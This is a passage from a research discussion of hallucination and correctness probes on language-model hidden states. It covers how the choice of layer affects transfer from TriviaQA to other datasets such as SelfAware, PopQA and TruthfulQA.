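The TriviaQA scores have intervals of about 0.06 on either side, which are too wide to rank the four layers. Researchers can claim that a layer is special only if the probe does clearly worse at other layers, and a flat profile doesn't show that. A flat profile could come from a signal that appears in the first quarter of the network and persists through the rest, or from different cues at different depths that happen to predict TriviaQA answers equally well.

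Transfer to SelfAware rises and falls with depth. After Chauhan corrected for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, and its interval began at 0.51. This is weak evidence for an early signal, since there were only 36 correct responses. The irregular pattern may be due more to the probes than to the layers. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries and Chauhan had only 500 TriviaQA answers, so many different directions would perfectly separate the correct training answers from the incorrect ones. Those directions can easily give different predictions on a new kind of question.

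The test also changes what "correct" means. A correct trivia answer states a fact, but a correct response to an unanswerable question presumably declines to answer. A probe that detected successful recall could therefore do well on TriviaQA but would not be expected to score those 36 responses highly.

### Whether the best layer transfers best

Of the four layers in Chauhan's results, the one with the highest TriviaQA score transferred worst. The four were effectively tied on TriviaQA, so this shows only that the TriviaQA score didn't help in choosing a layer, not that good layers transfer badly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a larger mismatch in Llama-3.3-70B, where the best layer for trivia was far deeper than the best one for simple sums.

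*Generalizable Probes* plots transfer layer by layer, but its reported scores all come from the layer that did best on TriviaQA validation questions, usually near the middle of the network. Those scores show that a layer chosen this way can transfer, but they don't show whether another layer would transfer better. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe that did worst on the validation questions did best on PopQA. It used the difference between the average states at layer 11 and scored 0.54 in validation and 0.67 on PopQA. The neural network probe at layer 20 scored 0.79 in validation and 0.57 on PopQA. These are different kinds of probe, so the choice of layer may not explain the difference in scores.

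Two datasets can also have similar best depths without sharing a signal. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained versions of DRIFT at single layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The AUROC rose from 0.74 at 20% of depth to 0.90 at 85% on HaluBench, and from 0.61 at 20% to 0.72 at 80% on TruthfulQA. Yet the full DRIFT probe, trained on HaluBench, scored only 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The probe evidently needs a different direction for each dataset, as the near-perpendicular task directions of Armstrong and colleagues suggest.

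The best layer within a dataset therefore does not reliably transfer best, and none of these studies identifies a depth that does so across models and datasets. Researchers who need a probe to work on new questions can choose its layer using a separate dataset that includes errors the model makes confidently and consistently, since a layer that does well on ordinary errors may be detecting only weak recall or inconsistent answers.
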